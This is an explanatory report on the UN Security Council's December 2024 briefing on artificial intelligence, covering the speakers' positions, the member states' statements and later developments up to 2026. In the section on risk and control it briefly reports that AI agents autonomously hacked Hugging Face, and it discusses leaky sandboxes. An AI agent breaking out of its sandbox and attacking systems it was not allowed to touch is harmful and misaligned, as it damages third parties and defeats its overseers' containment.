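# The UN Security Council's December 2024 briefing on artificial intelligence

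## How AI reached the Security Council, July 2023 to December 2024

On 19 December 2024 the United Nations Security Council, the body responsible for international peace and security, held its second formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI). US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting. The members heard briefings from UN Secretary-General António Guterres and two computer scientists, Yann LeCun of Meta and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. All fifteen members spoke, and the Council adopted no decision.

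### What the Council can do with a subject

The Council's strongest instrument is the resolution, which can bind every UN member. A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the US, China, Russia, France and the UK) can veto it by voting against it. On 20 November 2024, a month before the AI meeting, the US vetoed a draft on a ceasefire in Gaza that the other fourteen members supported, as the advocacy site Human Rights Voices noted.

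A presidential statement is a formal text issued in the Council's name. It carries less legal weight than a resolution but is harder to get in one respect, because all fifteen members must agree to it and even an elected member without a veto can block it. Diplomats often settle such texts under a "silence procedure", in which the drafter circulates a version with a deadline and the text stands if nobody objects in time. A briefing needs no vote or agreed text. Invited speakers inform the members, the members make statements, and the meeting can end there.

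The Council's presidency passes to another member each month in English alphabetical order. The country holding it almost always organises a few "signature events" on subjects its government picks, often with a minister or head of government presiding. A president can therefore put a new subject before the Council without first persuading the other members to act on it, which is how AI got there both times.

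### Two presidencies and a year of resolutions

The Council held meetings on technology in peacekeeping in August 2021 and on technology and security in May 2022. Its first formal meeting on AI was a briefing on 18 July 2023, during the UK's presidency, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview by Security Council Report, an independent research organisation that follows the Council's work. British Foreign Secretary James Cleverly chaired the meeting. The briefers were Guterres; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; and Zeng Yi, a Chinese researcher on AI ethics. According to the United Nations account of the meeting, Clark warned that governments could not leave the development of AI to private companies alone. He argued that a system that helps biologists might also help somebody build a biological weapon, and that people keep finding uses for these systems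 that nobody foresaw.

Guterres backed calls for a new UN body to govern AI. Reuters reported in ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* that his models were the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The IAEA sends inspectors, whereas the aviation body sets standards and the climate panel only assesses evidence. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted the UN to have the central role in setting principles, while the American representative warned against using AI to censor or repress people. Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy questioned whether the Council should discuss AI at all. He thought the subject belonged with experts in specialised forums, and that their work could take several years.

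In 2024 the General Assembly took the lead. All 193 member states have a seat there, and most of its resolutions are recommendations. On 21 March it adopted a US-led resolution (78/265) on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and on 1 July a China-led resolution (78/311) on cooperation in building AI capacity. Each sponsor then formed a "group of friends", an informal caucus of supportive states. The US set up its group with Morocco, and China chairs the other with Zambia, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Both resolutions were about development and largely did not address war.

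Switzerland brought the security question back to the Council during its presidency in October. Its briefing of 21 October covered scientific developments in general, with speakers from disarmament research, neuroscience and security governance. The subjects included quantum technology and artificial general intelligence (United Nations, 2024). Switzerland had also drafted a presidential statement, which was under silence procedure until the morning of the meeting (Security Council Report, 2024). The Council adopted it unanimously.

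The need for unanimity weakened the wording of the UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024). Members recognised that converging scientific fields might bring an unprecedented acceleration in capabilities within the decade, with possible good and bad effects on peace. They expressed a "continued commitment to take into account scientific advances more systematically", but qualified it with "where appropriate" and "in line with its mandate". The text does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Still, members who wanted the Council to take up AI could now cite an agreed sentence.

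That autumn, the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea submitted a draft resolution on military AI to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. It affirmed that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies to the military use of AI. The committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Every member of the Security Council voted in favour except Russia, which feared the text would fragment work already under way elsewhere. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239 on 24 December, five days after Blinken's meeting. According to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), member states also asked the Secretary-General to report on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons.

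### The Advisory Body's final report

Guterres had meanwhile asked a group of experts what role the UN should play in governing AI. The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence began work in October 2023 with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served in a personal capacity. Carme Artigas, a former Spanish government official, and James Manyika of Google co-chaired the group. Its members included Zeng Yi, who had briefed the Council in July 2023, and people from Microsoft and OpenAI. The group published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The group described the text as a majority consensus, so no member had to endorse every point.

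The Advisory Body identified a "global governance deficit" made up of three gaps, and it documented the gap in representation best. It checked which countries had joined each of seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US. Another 118 had joined none, including 48 of 54 African states. The sample is small, and the count leaves out countries whose only link to an initiative is through the European Union or the African Union, but the imbalance is too large for either choice to explain.

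The coordination gap existed both among these initiatives and within the UN, where dozens of documents touch on AI but no agency has a mandate covering the whole subject. On implementation, the Advisory Body found that compliance depended mostly on goodwill and that many countries lacked the people, computing power and data to act on their commitments.

The Advisory Body then made seven recommendations. To build shared knowledge, it proposed an international scientific panel of perhaps 30 to 50 experts. They would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests on AI and the UN's development goals, and extra reports when a new danger appeared. The aim was to narrow the gap in knowledge between companies with expensive laboratories and everyone else. The panel's findings would inform a policy dialogue among governments, companies and civil society,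 held twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. States could use the dialogue to compare their rules and, if they chose, to report AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

By mid-2024 the main international standards organisations had published 117 standards related to AI, but common terms such as "fairness" and "safety" still had no agreed definition. A standards exchange was meant to address this by keeping a register of definitions and standards, debating their quality and identifying gaps. It would not write standards of its own.

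The next proposals were mainly for countries without an AI industry. A capacity development network would link training centres around the world and give officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs access to their expertise, data and computing power. A global fund for AI would help pay for this. None of the 100 most powerful computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. The Advisory Body estimated that $350 million to $1 billion a year was needed, including contributions in kind, which was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. It promised only a "floor under the AI divide", since even rich companies struggle to obtain the most advanced computing.

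A global AI data framework would set out common principles for training data, including where the data come from and who may use them. It would also promote template contracts and data trusts, in which trustees control access to pooled data on the owners' behalf. None of this had to become binding law. The Advisory Body wanted a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate this work, reporting to the Secretary-General and concentrating on civilian uses.

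The list does not include an international AI agency, although Guterres had supported a new body in 2023 and the Advisory Body's terms of reference invited recommendations on the functions, form and timeline of one. This was partly because the Advisory Body had found little interest among states in an expensive new organisation, and had concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. People it consulted also pointed out that such powers require treaty obligations to enforce, and states had not agreed any.

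The nuclear model also fit AI poorly. The IAEA rests on a bargain in which states share the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology in exchange for guarantees against new weapons. Inspectors can check those guarantees because nuclear work depends on particular materials that states largely control, and because the weapons are expensive and hard to hide. The Advisory Body expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide. It also noted that companies as well as states hold the most powerful AI capabilities.

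It said it might reconsider if the risks grew "more serious, and more concentrated". The thresholds it suggested were the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which it did not see in the systems of 2024. An agency might then set safety norms, investigate incidents, verify compliance and coordinate emergency responses.

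The Advisory Body partly acknowledged a tension in this position. It warned that waiting for a threat to emerge could make any response too late, yet two of its three thresholds describe a danger that has more or less arrived. It proposed monitoring, in which the scientific panel would commission research on the question, the policy dialogue could share news of incidents, and member states would decide whether to begin a formal process. This would help states notice the danger, but it does less about the time they would then need to build an institution. One of the report's own precedents is discouraging, since limits on chemical weapons began with the Hague Conventions of 1899 and culminated in a full convention only in 1993.

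The final report makes no recommendations to the Security Council. It mentions the Council in a passage on the IAEA, whose nuclear inspections are backed by the threat of Council action, but none of its seven recommendations gives the Council a role. The Advisory Body did consider the use of AI in war. It held three consultations on peace and security, and 75 per cent of the experts it polled in May 2024 were concerned or very concerned about states using AI in armed conflict. It addressed its advice on military AI directly to governments, urging them to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, to draw clear red lines against uses such as letting AI select and engage targets on its own, and to review new weapons for legality. It also listed tasks for a possible future agency, including monitoring AI systems that could threaten international peace and security, but did not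 work out how the agency would relate to the Council, which already works in that field.

### What member states kept in the Global Digital Compact

Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the Pact for the Future, at the Summit of the Future on 22 September 2024. They had been negotiating it for months, and the Advisory Body's interim report had been available since December 2023, so the Compact was not simply a reply to the final report. Comparing the Compact with that report still shows how far governments were willing to go.

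In the Global Digital Compact, member states accepted the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, under the names Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and left the detailed terms for later talks. They dropped the proposal to hold the dialogue twice a year, and they did not create the proposed global fund. Instead, as Guterres told the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024) in December, the Compact "requests options for innovative financing" to build AI capabilities.

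Governments adopted none of the other proposals as separate institutions. They called on standards organisations to work together instead of creating a standards exchange, and promised partnerships on AI capacity instead of the dedicated network the Advisory Body had wanted. They sent data governance to a working group under an existing UN commission. Instead of creating an AI office, they asked the Secretary-General to propose an office to coordinate the UN's digital work in general. On the whole, proposals for assessing and discussing AI survived best, while those that needed sizeable new funds or gave the UN a dedicated AI staff were weakened.

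The Pact itself addressed military AI. Member states committed to continue assessing the technology's risks and opportunities, but they did not say that the Security Council should do this.

### The American invitation

The US held the presidency in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and made a briefing on AI one of its signature events. Presidencies usually circulate a concept note to guide the discussion. The British note for July 2023 is an official document, S/2023/528, attached to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023), and the Swiss concept paper of October 2024 is S/2024/708. The American note does not seem to have been issued as an official UN document. Its entry in Security Council Report's *Concept Note* (2024) has no document number, and Blinken cited none when he opened the meeting.

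Security Council Report relayed four questions from the US. The US asked how the international community could ensure the responsible development and use of AI, and how it could govern AI to serve peace and security while narrowing digital divides. It also asked what more states could do to identify and reduce risks while avoiding a patchwork of rules that might hamper innovation and prevent developing countries from benefiting. Finally, it asked about safeguards for AI in the military domain.

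Only the last of the four questions is directly about armed forces, and none is about what the Security Council itself should do. The United States addressed them to "the international community" and to "member states". They would have suited a General Assembly debate just as well, so they were easy for most members to answer and unlikely to lead to a Council decision.

Divisions in the Council may have influenced the choice of subject as much as AI itself did. Blinken led two meetings that day, one on AI and one on the war in Sudan. *Blinken announces aid for Sudan and talks about AI risks*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described the pairing as "an apparent bid to produce a modicum of consensus". Russia and China had blocked all Council action condemning the invasion of Ukraine, and US officials thought another session on that war would probably waste everyone's time with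 Donald Trump about to take office. The US was nearly always in the minority on Gaza.

This is the reporters' inference, and the United States had other reasons to choose AI, including that it led in the technology and had written the Assembly's first resolution on it. But the voting record makes the inference plausible. The Assembly had adopted both the US-led and the China-led resolutions without a vote, and only two states had opposed the text on military AI in committee. Russia was one of the two, and it had a veto in the Council and had doubted since July 2023 that AI belonged there.

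## What Guterres, LeCun and Li told the Council

### Guterres: governance is falling behind

Guterres began by saying that AI was developing faster than governments' ability to govern it. Models were becoming more powerful and easier to obtain, and had begun to automate decisions. He thought this gap was most dangerous in war. But he credited AI tools with helping to identify food shortages, predict displacement and clear landmines, and said they could soon detect patterns of unrest before violence broke out.

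Guterres's most serious warning was that AI is eroding human control over the use of force. According to the Council's verbatim record, he cited reports that algorithms had played a part in life-and-death decisions, from intelligence assessments to target selection, but named no country or system. He called the integration of AI with nuclear weapons "particularly alarming". He also warned that cyberattacks could cripple a country's infrastructure and that quantum computing combined with AI could breach the strongest digital defences.

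Guterres also described dangers that had little to do with weapons. Deepfakes, realistic fabricated recordings or images, could set off a diplomatic crisis or incite unrest. Data centres use large amounts of energy and water, and the rush for critical minerals was creating what he called dangerous competition for resources. He described AI targeting and the competition for minerals as already happening, and the deepfake crisis and the quantum attack as possible, without saying how likely they were.

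Guterres asked member states to move quickly on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, both promised in the Global Digital Compact. He also repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and wanted "new prohibitions and restrictions" on autonomous weapons by 2026. A ban would go further than restrictions, which would leave some of these weapons legal under conditions. He seemed to lean towards a ban, since he added that no country should rely on AI to select or engage targets autonomously.

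Little of this was the Security Council's responsibility. The Panel and the Dialogue depended on the General Assembly, and states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. Guterres asked the Council's members to "lead by example" and to keep technological competition from destabilising international peace. He mentioned that he had supported a new UN body in 2023 but did not renew that support.

### LeCun: free models for every culture

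Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for his work on deep learning. He predicted that people would soon get almost all their information through AI assistants on smartphones or smart glasses. He argued that the makers of these assistants would then have great influence over what people read, and said many governments found it unacceptable for "a handful of companies" to have that control.

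Developers first train a foundation model, a large model that learns from broad data, and then fine-tune it for a particular use. As a remedy, LeCun wanted many fine-tuned systems that reflected all the world's cultures and values. He thought this was possible only if the foundation model had learned from material in every language. He said foundation models had to be free and open source, and data centres in many countries had to share the work of training them.

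LeCun cited Meta's Llama models as evidence. People had downloaded them 650 million times since mid-2023, and developers had published 85,000 models derived from them. The download count doesn't show how many people used the models, but the figures do show that many developers wanted a model they could adapt themselves. Neither figure is relevant to his second condition, because Meta trained Llama itself.

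LeCun said open models would inevitably dominate because infrastructure software always ends up open. He described the software of the internet and of mobile networks as "entirely open-source". That is an overstatement. Linux and other open systems run a large share of the internet, but iPhones and much network equipment run on proprietary software. His claim of inevitability is also hard to reconcile with his request that governments protect open models from regulation. Presumably he meant that open models would dominate unless the law prevented it.

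LeCun wanted rigorous testing of foundation models, including "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But he saw no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He called predictions of a flood of AI-generated disinformation "clearly overblown". He said current systems did not understand the real world, had no persistent memory and "cannot really reason or plan".

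LeCun expected AI to eventually match and surpass human intellect, "probably over the next decade or two". The verbatim record attaches those words to a sentence about control, but they make more sense as an estimate of when AI would reach that level. He said these systems would do what people told them, within guardrails that would work like inviolable laws. He gave no method for building such guardrails, and human laws are a weak comparison because people break them.

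He ended by proposing that governments collect cultural material, provide AI supercomputers in several regions and agree on a way to train one free, universal foundation model across them. He also proposed that they unify their regulations so as not to hinder open-source models.

Meta had a direct interest in the second proposal. It earns its money mainly from advertising, so it could afford to give Llama away instead of selling access to it. Outside developers who improved Llama also helped Meta compete with companies that do sell access to their models. Rules that burdened open models would have hurt Meta more than most of its rivals. This interest doesn't make LeCun's argument wrong, but he worked for the company he named as the leading practitioner of the policy he was recommending.

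### Li: public money and better evidence

Fei-Fei Li, known for her work on computer vision, spoke by videoconference, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. She said that training AI takes so much computing power and data that a few very large corporations and a few countries do most of the innovating. She concluded that governments should invest in basic research, education and computing with what she called a "moonshot mentality". Her example was the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing and government datasets, and she wanted the same thing on a global scale.

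Li also proposed a multilateral AI research institute, a network of research hubs that would pool experts and resources from many countries. It would do research and set global norms, "rooted in democratic values", for developing and using AI. Including China and Russia would have made such norms hard to agree on, but without those countries the norms would hardly have been global.

Finally, Li asked for policy based on evidence. Researchers had identified risks such as algorithmic bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems, but much about their scale and impact was still unknown, so she wanted a global research agenda to study them.

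Li's text, published in *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security* (Li, 2024), matches the record in substance. It names the proposed institute, the Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI), and notes that she spoke in an individual capacity. Li had interests of her own. Her academic field would gain from public computing, and she co-founded World Labs, which works on the "spatial intelligence" she described to the Council.

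### Where the briefers disagreed

The three disagreed most clearly about disinformation. Guterres thought deepfakes could undermine "the very foundations of societies", LeCun thought the danger was exaggerated, and Li thought nobody yet knew how large it was. None of them cited a study. Based on what they told the Council, Li's position is the easiest to defend, since missing evidence is a poor reason for either alarm or reassurance. But research takes time, and Guterres argued that every delay in setting international guardrails adds to the risk.

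All three objected to the concentration of power but proposed different remedies. Guterres wanted every country to have a seat in UN talks, LeCun wanted the models to be free, and Li wanted publicly funded computing. The regional supercomputers LeCun proposed and the research hubs Li proposed are similar, and a government could have supported both. The difference is that a free model still has to come from somebody who can afford to train it, and if that is a company, it can later decide to stop releasing its models for free.

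LeCun and Guterres differed most on regulation, though they were partly talking about different things. Guterres made his firmest demands about weapons, while LeCun worried about rules on publishing models, and neither addressed the other's subject. Li asked governments to see AI as something to invest in as well as regulate, and she supported global safety standards.

### Can AI reason and plan?

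LeCun told the Council that AI "cannot really reason or plan." This was open to dispute when he said it, because three months earlier OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to work through problems step by step. By late 2026 it could no longer be defended as a general claim.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with the AI model Fable. The conjecture held that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, so that the map never flattens space at any point, then another polynomial map can undo it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians verified the counterexample.

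In August OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The mathematician Gowers (2026) discussed two of them in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* One was the first construction of a "non-sofic" group. Groups are the algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and a non-sofic group is one that finite permutations cannot approximate. The other problem concerned a set of points in which every pair is joined by a line in one of *k* colours. With enough points, three of them must form a triangle of a single colour. The AI proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially in *k*, a result Gowers had not necessarily expected to see in his lifetime.

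Gowers rejects the idea that the models are only searching quickly for counterexamples, because they also find proofs of difficult statements. He did not think they were better than all humans at every part of mathematics, since their speed would then have produced many more results. But he was far less doubtful than LeCun was in 2024.

Software agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, cast some doubt on LeCun's remark about planning. Some of the evidence comes from Meta, his former employer. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes agents that fixed bugs and added features in a real iPhone app, and that ran a video-editing program from start to finish, checking footage frame by frame. The model can draw on a million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) during a task, but LeCun had in mind memory that lasts from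 one task to the next.

LeCun does not dispute that AI can do much of this. In January 2026 he said that models can pass the bar exam and write code because "language is easy", as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos. He pointed instead to the lack of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere. In April, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost no AI agents could predict the results of their own actions. His alternative is a "world model", a system that predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world. A machine could then compare possible actions before choosing one. LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion to build such systems, so he has a financial stake in this view.

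Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports LeCun's latest argument, from an interview in late November 2026. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available online. At about three bytes each, 30 trillion tokens come to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which makes about 115 terabytes. A small child has therefore taken in as much data through sight alone as the largest models take in from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

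LeCun's calculation is correct but proves less than he wants. Bytes measure volume, and a child who looks at the same bedroom wall for an hour learns little from most of them. People born blind also reach human-level intelligence without any of this visual data. Developers no longer rely on text alone. Muse Spark Open, for example, handles several kinds of input. The mathematical results also show that a system can reason very well about abstract subjects without a child's grasp of the physical world. Only the parts of the 2024 claim about the physical world and efficient learning still hold. LeCun made both points to the Council, and his examples of robots and cars still support them.

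### Risk and control

LeCun's comparison of AI with search engines and textbooks was about the systems of 2024, so later systems cannot strictly refute it. But it would have been a poor guide to how AI developed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in one of several such incidents that year.

LeCun has "zero concerns" about these incidents, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said the agents had done exactly what people asked, and blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software. He considers such incidents entirely preventable. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, are deeply concerned about AI's risks. LeCun thinks talk of extinction is itself harmful, and said in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's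 blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that it was making some teenagers depressed.

He may be right that better sandboxes would have prevented the attack. But sandboxing depends on whoever runs the model, which is hard to reconcile with his case for open models. Once anyone can download a model, its developer no longer controls the sandbox, and every user has to build a good one. His position is also in some tension with his April lecture, in which he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous".

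*For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that he answered two common objections to open models at the UN's Open Source Week in June 2026. He said that a recipe for a biological weapon is fairly easy to get, but the weapon is hard to build. He also said that a system that finds weaknesses in software helps defenders fix them. Both points are reasonable, but neither supports "zero concerns", because AI might also help build the weapon, and defenders benefit only if they fix the weaknesses before somebody attacks.

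LeCun's forecast of superhuman AI in a decade or two cannot be judged yet. He has kept to it fairly closely. In April he said that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were "on a good path" to human-level intelligence. His assurance that such systems will stay under control cannot be judged yet either, but the failures of 2026 do not support it.

### Open models, and Meta's change of course

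Open models have spread widely since 2024 but have not taken the lead. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), an analysis by a researcher who follows open models closely, describes fast-growing demand from companies that want to run their own AI. Chinese developers have led in open models, and Lambert counts more than twenty of their models that would have been better than the best Western one if not for two American releases in October 2026. LeCun's prediction had no date, so it could still come true.

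Meta's own conduct has weakened LeCun's case more. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, Nolan (2025) read this as a possible retreat from openness. On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

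Meta did release open models. The small Muse Glimmer, which SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) covered, came out in August, and the much larger Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. But days before the October release, Meta had introduced stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept those closed.

Muse Spark Open is also "open" in a limited sense. Meta published its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download and adapt it. Open-source software can normally be used for any purpose, but Meta's licence, as Lambert explains, forbids certain uses, requires products to display "Built with Muse", and requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to seek a separate licence. Meta had required a similar label for Llama, which LeCun told the Council was open source.

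Nobody who had built on Llama had a say in any of these decisions. LeCun now makes much the same point in AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), where he says of open-weight models, "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." He had already set shared training as a condition in 2024, so his emphasis has changed more than his position. He still argues for open models after leaving Meta, which suggests he believed the case he made to the Council.

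Project Tapestry puts LeCun's first proposal into practice, but without the governments he had hoped would lead it. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it with LeCun as chief science adviser on the same day that Meta released its closed model. Each partner trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the updated weights to a central hub. The hub merges the weights and returns an improved model, so sensitive data never leave the partner's computers.

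The first results came on 1 September 2026, from sites in India, Australia and the United States. The method worked, but the result was about a third worse when the sites merged their weights half as often with the same total training. The Indian site had better hardware, finished early and absorbed only a couple of updates from the Australian site. This is a problem because the project is meant to include countries with very unequal computing power.

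The researchers also found that further training on culturally specific material changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. If that holds for larger models, adapting a shared model to a country's values will be harder than LeCun suggested to the Council. The AI Alliance plans a small base model by the end of 2026 and a frontier model no earlier than summer 2027, if it can find the money, data and computing power.

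### What became of Li's proposals

The United States has made some progress on Li's request for public computing, though its programme is national and she had asked for a global one. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported a lasting successor to the pilot she had praised, and the National Science Foundation, which leads the pilot, began looking for an organisation to run the successor.

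Stanford had already proposed the multilateral institute in a white paper before the briefing. The Scientific Panel that the UN has since created meets part of Li's request for better evidence, but it assesses research and does not run laboratories. Project Tapestry is closer to the pooling of resources she described, since universities and companies in several countries take part. However, it has no mandate from governments and exists to train models, while Li wanted an institute that would also set the rules for using them.

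## What the United States, China, Russia and the other members said

### The United States: voluntary pledges and talk of enforcement

Blinken, who was chairing the meeting, spoke first among the members and gave the American position. He said AI could speed up progress on nearly 80 per cent of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. But he warned that hackers could use it to make cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace, and that a malfunctioning algorithm in a weapon could accidentally start a conflict. He said repressive governments were already using AI surveillance against journalists and dissidents.

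Most of his speech listed what the United States had done about these risks. American companies had promised the government that they would develop tools such as watermarks, which help people recognise AI-generated content, and protect their models from hackers. Under Japan's leadership, the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies had expanded those promises into a code of conduct for developers everywhere. The code recommends that developers test for safety risks, study possible harms and publish their systems' limitations. In November 2024 the US had launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose researchers were working on shared benchmarks for testing models. Nearly 60 governments had also accepted American guidelines on military AI, which call for senior officials to oversee it and for armed forces to use it in line with the law of armed conflict.

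None of these is legally binding. The only binding agreement Blinken listed was a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy that the US, the European Union and nine other countries had signed that year. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, drafted the treaty, which does not cover national defence.

Blinken also said that the US and its partners had "developed a global consensus on AI". Of the items he listed, only the two General Assembly resolutions had global consensus, since every member state had accepted them. China and Russia belong neither to the G7 nor to the group of governments behind the military guidelines.

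Blinken then went much further, asking members to use their collective power to "help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI", according to the Council's verbatim record. "Enforce" is a serious word there because the Council can impose sanctions and authorise force. He pointed out that the Council had already adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, but he did not say which norms he meant or how anyone would detect a breach. The US and China, where most of the leading developers are, could also veto enforcement against themselves.

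### China: no rules made by a few countries

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI a "double-edged sword" and listed China's own AI policies, including a 2017 national development plan, a 2021 code of ethics, and a 2023 measure that he described as the world's first legislation on generative AI. President Xi Jinping also proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023.

Fu made three proposals to the international community. Among them, he called for clear guidelines that gave security and development equal weight and kept AI from becoming a tool for war or "hegemony". He also called for better governance, including risk assessments, testing and different rules for different categories of system. Most of these ideas, particularly testing, seem compatible with Blinken's position.

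Fu and Blinken differed over Fu's third proposal, closer international cooperation. Fu said AI was "not a cake to be divided among a small group of people", and objected to a few countries writing rules and imposing them on everyone else. He also opposed technology barriers based on ideology, which he called "small enclaves with high walls". American officials had used a similar phrase, "small yard, high fence", for their policy of strict export controls on a narrow range of advanced technology. CGTN (2024), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Fu had made the same complaint at the Council's science briefing in October.

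Supporters of export controls say the controls affect less than 1 per cent of world trade. In the First Committee that autumn, China's delegate had replied that this small share can include the cutting-edge equipment poorer countries need to catch up, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. China has an obvious interest here, since it is a main target of American controls. But Fu's point about who writes the rules doesn't depend on that interest, because seven governments did write a code for developers all over the world.

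China's representative instead proposed making the UN "the main channel" for governing AI, because every state belongs to it. He did not say what part the Security Council should play. China therefore neither supported Blinken on enforcement nor joined Russia in objecting to the Council as a forum.

### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

Blinken and Fu both cited a statement that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi had made in Lima on 16 November 2024. The two governments' accounts of that meeting are nearly identical on nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says the leaders affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) says they stressed that need. Biden's national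 security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

The accounts differ on other AI risks. In the American version, the leaders also agreed on the need to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese ministry left out both points and mentioned only cooperation and "AI for good for all". But Fu, speaking for China in a public meeting, included both points when he addressed the Council, which confirmed the fuller American account.

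Biden and Xi's commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas Guterres had just told the Council to avoid integrating AI with nuclear weapons "at all costs". It leaves both militaries free to use AI to detect an incoming attack or to advise the person who decides how to respond. A leader with a few minutes to act might simply approve what the system recommends. Neither government proposed a way to check that the other was keeping its word. None of the other members discussed AI in nuclear decisions, although Russia, France and the UK also have nuclear weapons.

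### Russia: Washington exempts itself

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the American concept note had been "quite entertaining to read". He thought the US wanted an international system for governing AI that would exempt certain industries and states. The four questions that Security Council Report relayed from the note contain no such exemption, though one is about how to avoid hampering innovation.

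Nebenzia more broadly accused Washington of imposing rules on others and then exempting itself. He said the US had helped create the world trade system but was now blocking the work of the World Trade Organization, and that it had promoted action on climate change while increasing its own oil and gas production. The trade example is fair, since the US had for years refused to let the WTO fill vacancies on its appeals body. But his argument is about American conduct in general, and a country that breaks trade rules can still propose good rules for AI.

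Nebenzia's one example from AI was NtechLab, a Russian facial recognition company. The US-led resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", but on 11 December, eight days before the meeting, the US blacklisted what he called four Russian information technology companies. He said NtechLab's developers had beaten a Google team in a competition at the University of Washington, and implied that the US was getting rid of a rival.

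Nebenzia left out the American reason for the listing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2024), NtechLab and another Russian company, Technology Videoanalysis, supplied facial recognition software that the Russian government used to track and target peaceful protesters and activists. Blinken had just described this kind of surveillance to the Council. Nebenzia was also wrong about the other two companies. The US listed Aviasnab and Gorizont for supplying aircraft parts and other components to Myanmar's military, which had attacked civilians from the air. The same rule also listed two Chinese companies over surveillance or policing.

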